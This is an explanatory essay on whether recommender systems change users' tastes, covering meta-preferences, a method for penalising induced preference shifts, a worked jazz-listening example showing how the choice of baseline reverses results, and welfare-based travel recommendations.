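Survey answers may depend on what the recommender has been showing people. If more Reels viewers report that videos match their interests, Facebook may have found better videos, or viewers' interests may have moved towards the videos it already had, and the survey result would be the same in both cases.

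Franklin and colleagues argue that behaviour creates preferences as well as being shaped by them. A listener who hears ambient music at work every day may come to like it. That isn't necessarily bad, since people also acquire tastes from friends, teachers and radio stations. To separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, the researchers use meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone who enjoys celebrity gossip may wish she didn't.

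People can also care about how their preferences change. A listener might be glad to have learned to love opera from a friend, but resent the same taste if she discovered a company had cultivated it to sell her tickets. Franklin and colleagues call this a preference-change preference, and they distinguish permissible change from manipulation partly on this basis. They argue for studying the subject but don't measure how much recommenders alter taste. The X experiment provides firmer evidence of influence, though on political attitudes and the accounts people follow.

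Micah Carroll, a co-author of the Twitter audit, had proposed a way to estimate such changes before a company releases a new recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), he, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under the new recommender. They then compare the prediction with changes they count as safe, such as those that would occur without the system's interference. Finally, they train the recommender to seek engagement while keeping changes in users' preferences close to the safe ones. They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew.

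In simplified form, the recommender's objective becomes:

score = predicted engagement − λ × distance from the baseline preferences

The constant λ determines how much engagement a company will give up to avoid changing people's tastes. The baseline matters just as much. Suppose a listener currently wants jazz 60% of the time. Recommender A would get 100 hours of listening from her over a year and reduce that share to 30%. Recommender B would get 92 hours and reduce it to 50%. If each percentage point of distance costs half an hour, the scores are:

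| Baseline | Jazz share under the baseline | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her taste stays as it is | 60% | 85 | 87 |
| She hears songs at random | 55% | 87.5 | 89.5 |
| She hears what her friends play | 35% | 97.5 | 84.5 |

With the same listener and the same predictions, B wins under the first two baselines and A wins under the third. The data can't show which baseline is right. Using her frozen taste as the baseline counts all growth as damage. Nobody normally discovers music through random songs, and her friends' choices may come from a recommender. The chronological feed on X has a similar problem as a baseline, because users may have found the accounts they follow through recommendations.

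Other researchers avoid the question of changing tastes by asking whether a recommendation leaves someone better off than her alternatives would. For outings, *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) subtracts the burden of the journey from the enjoyment. Suppose a restaurant across town offers 10 units of enjoyment with a travel burden of 6, for a net benefit of 4, while a nearby café offers 7 with a burden of 1, for a net 6. Choosing the restaurant would cause a regret of 2. Under one of the paper's rules, the system would suggest the restaurant only if that regret was within a set tolerance, and it would make no suggestion if no option qualified.

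This method also needs a baseline. Uğurel and Yabe want to compare a recommendation with what the person would have chosen on her own, but their formula uses the best available option as the baseline, as though she would always find it. If she would have eaten a sandwich at her desk, worth 3, the restaurant was an improvement of 1. They test their rules in a simulation because nobody can observe how the same evening would have gone without the recommendation.

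A baseline can be a value judgement and still be useful. A team could try several and look for results that hold under most of them. If a recommender pushed listeners towards a narrower range of music than they would get from random songs, their friends or their own past habits, the team would have good reason to investigate, whichever baseline it preferred. The team could also ask listeners which changes in their taste they would welcome, but it would have to ask before releasing the new recommender, because afterwards the recommender might have shaped their answers.
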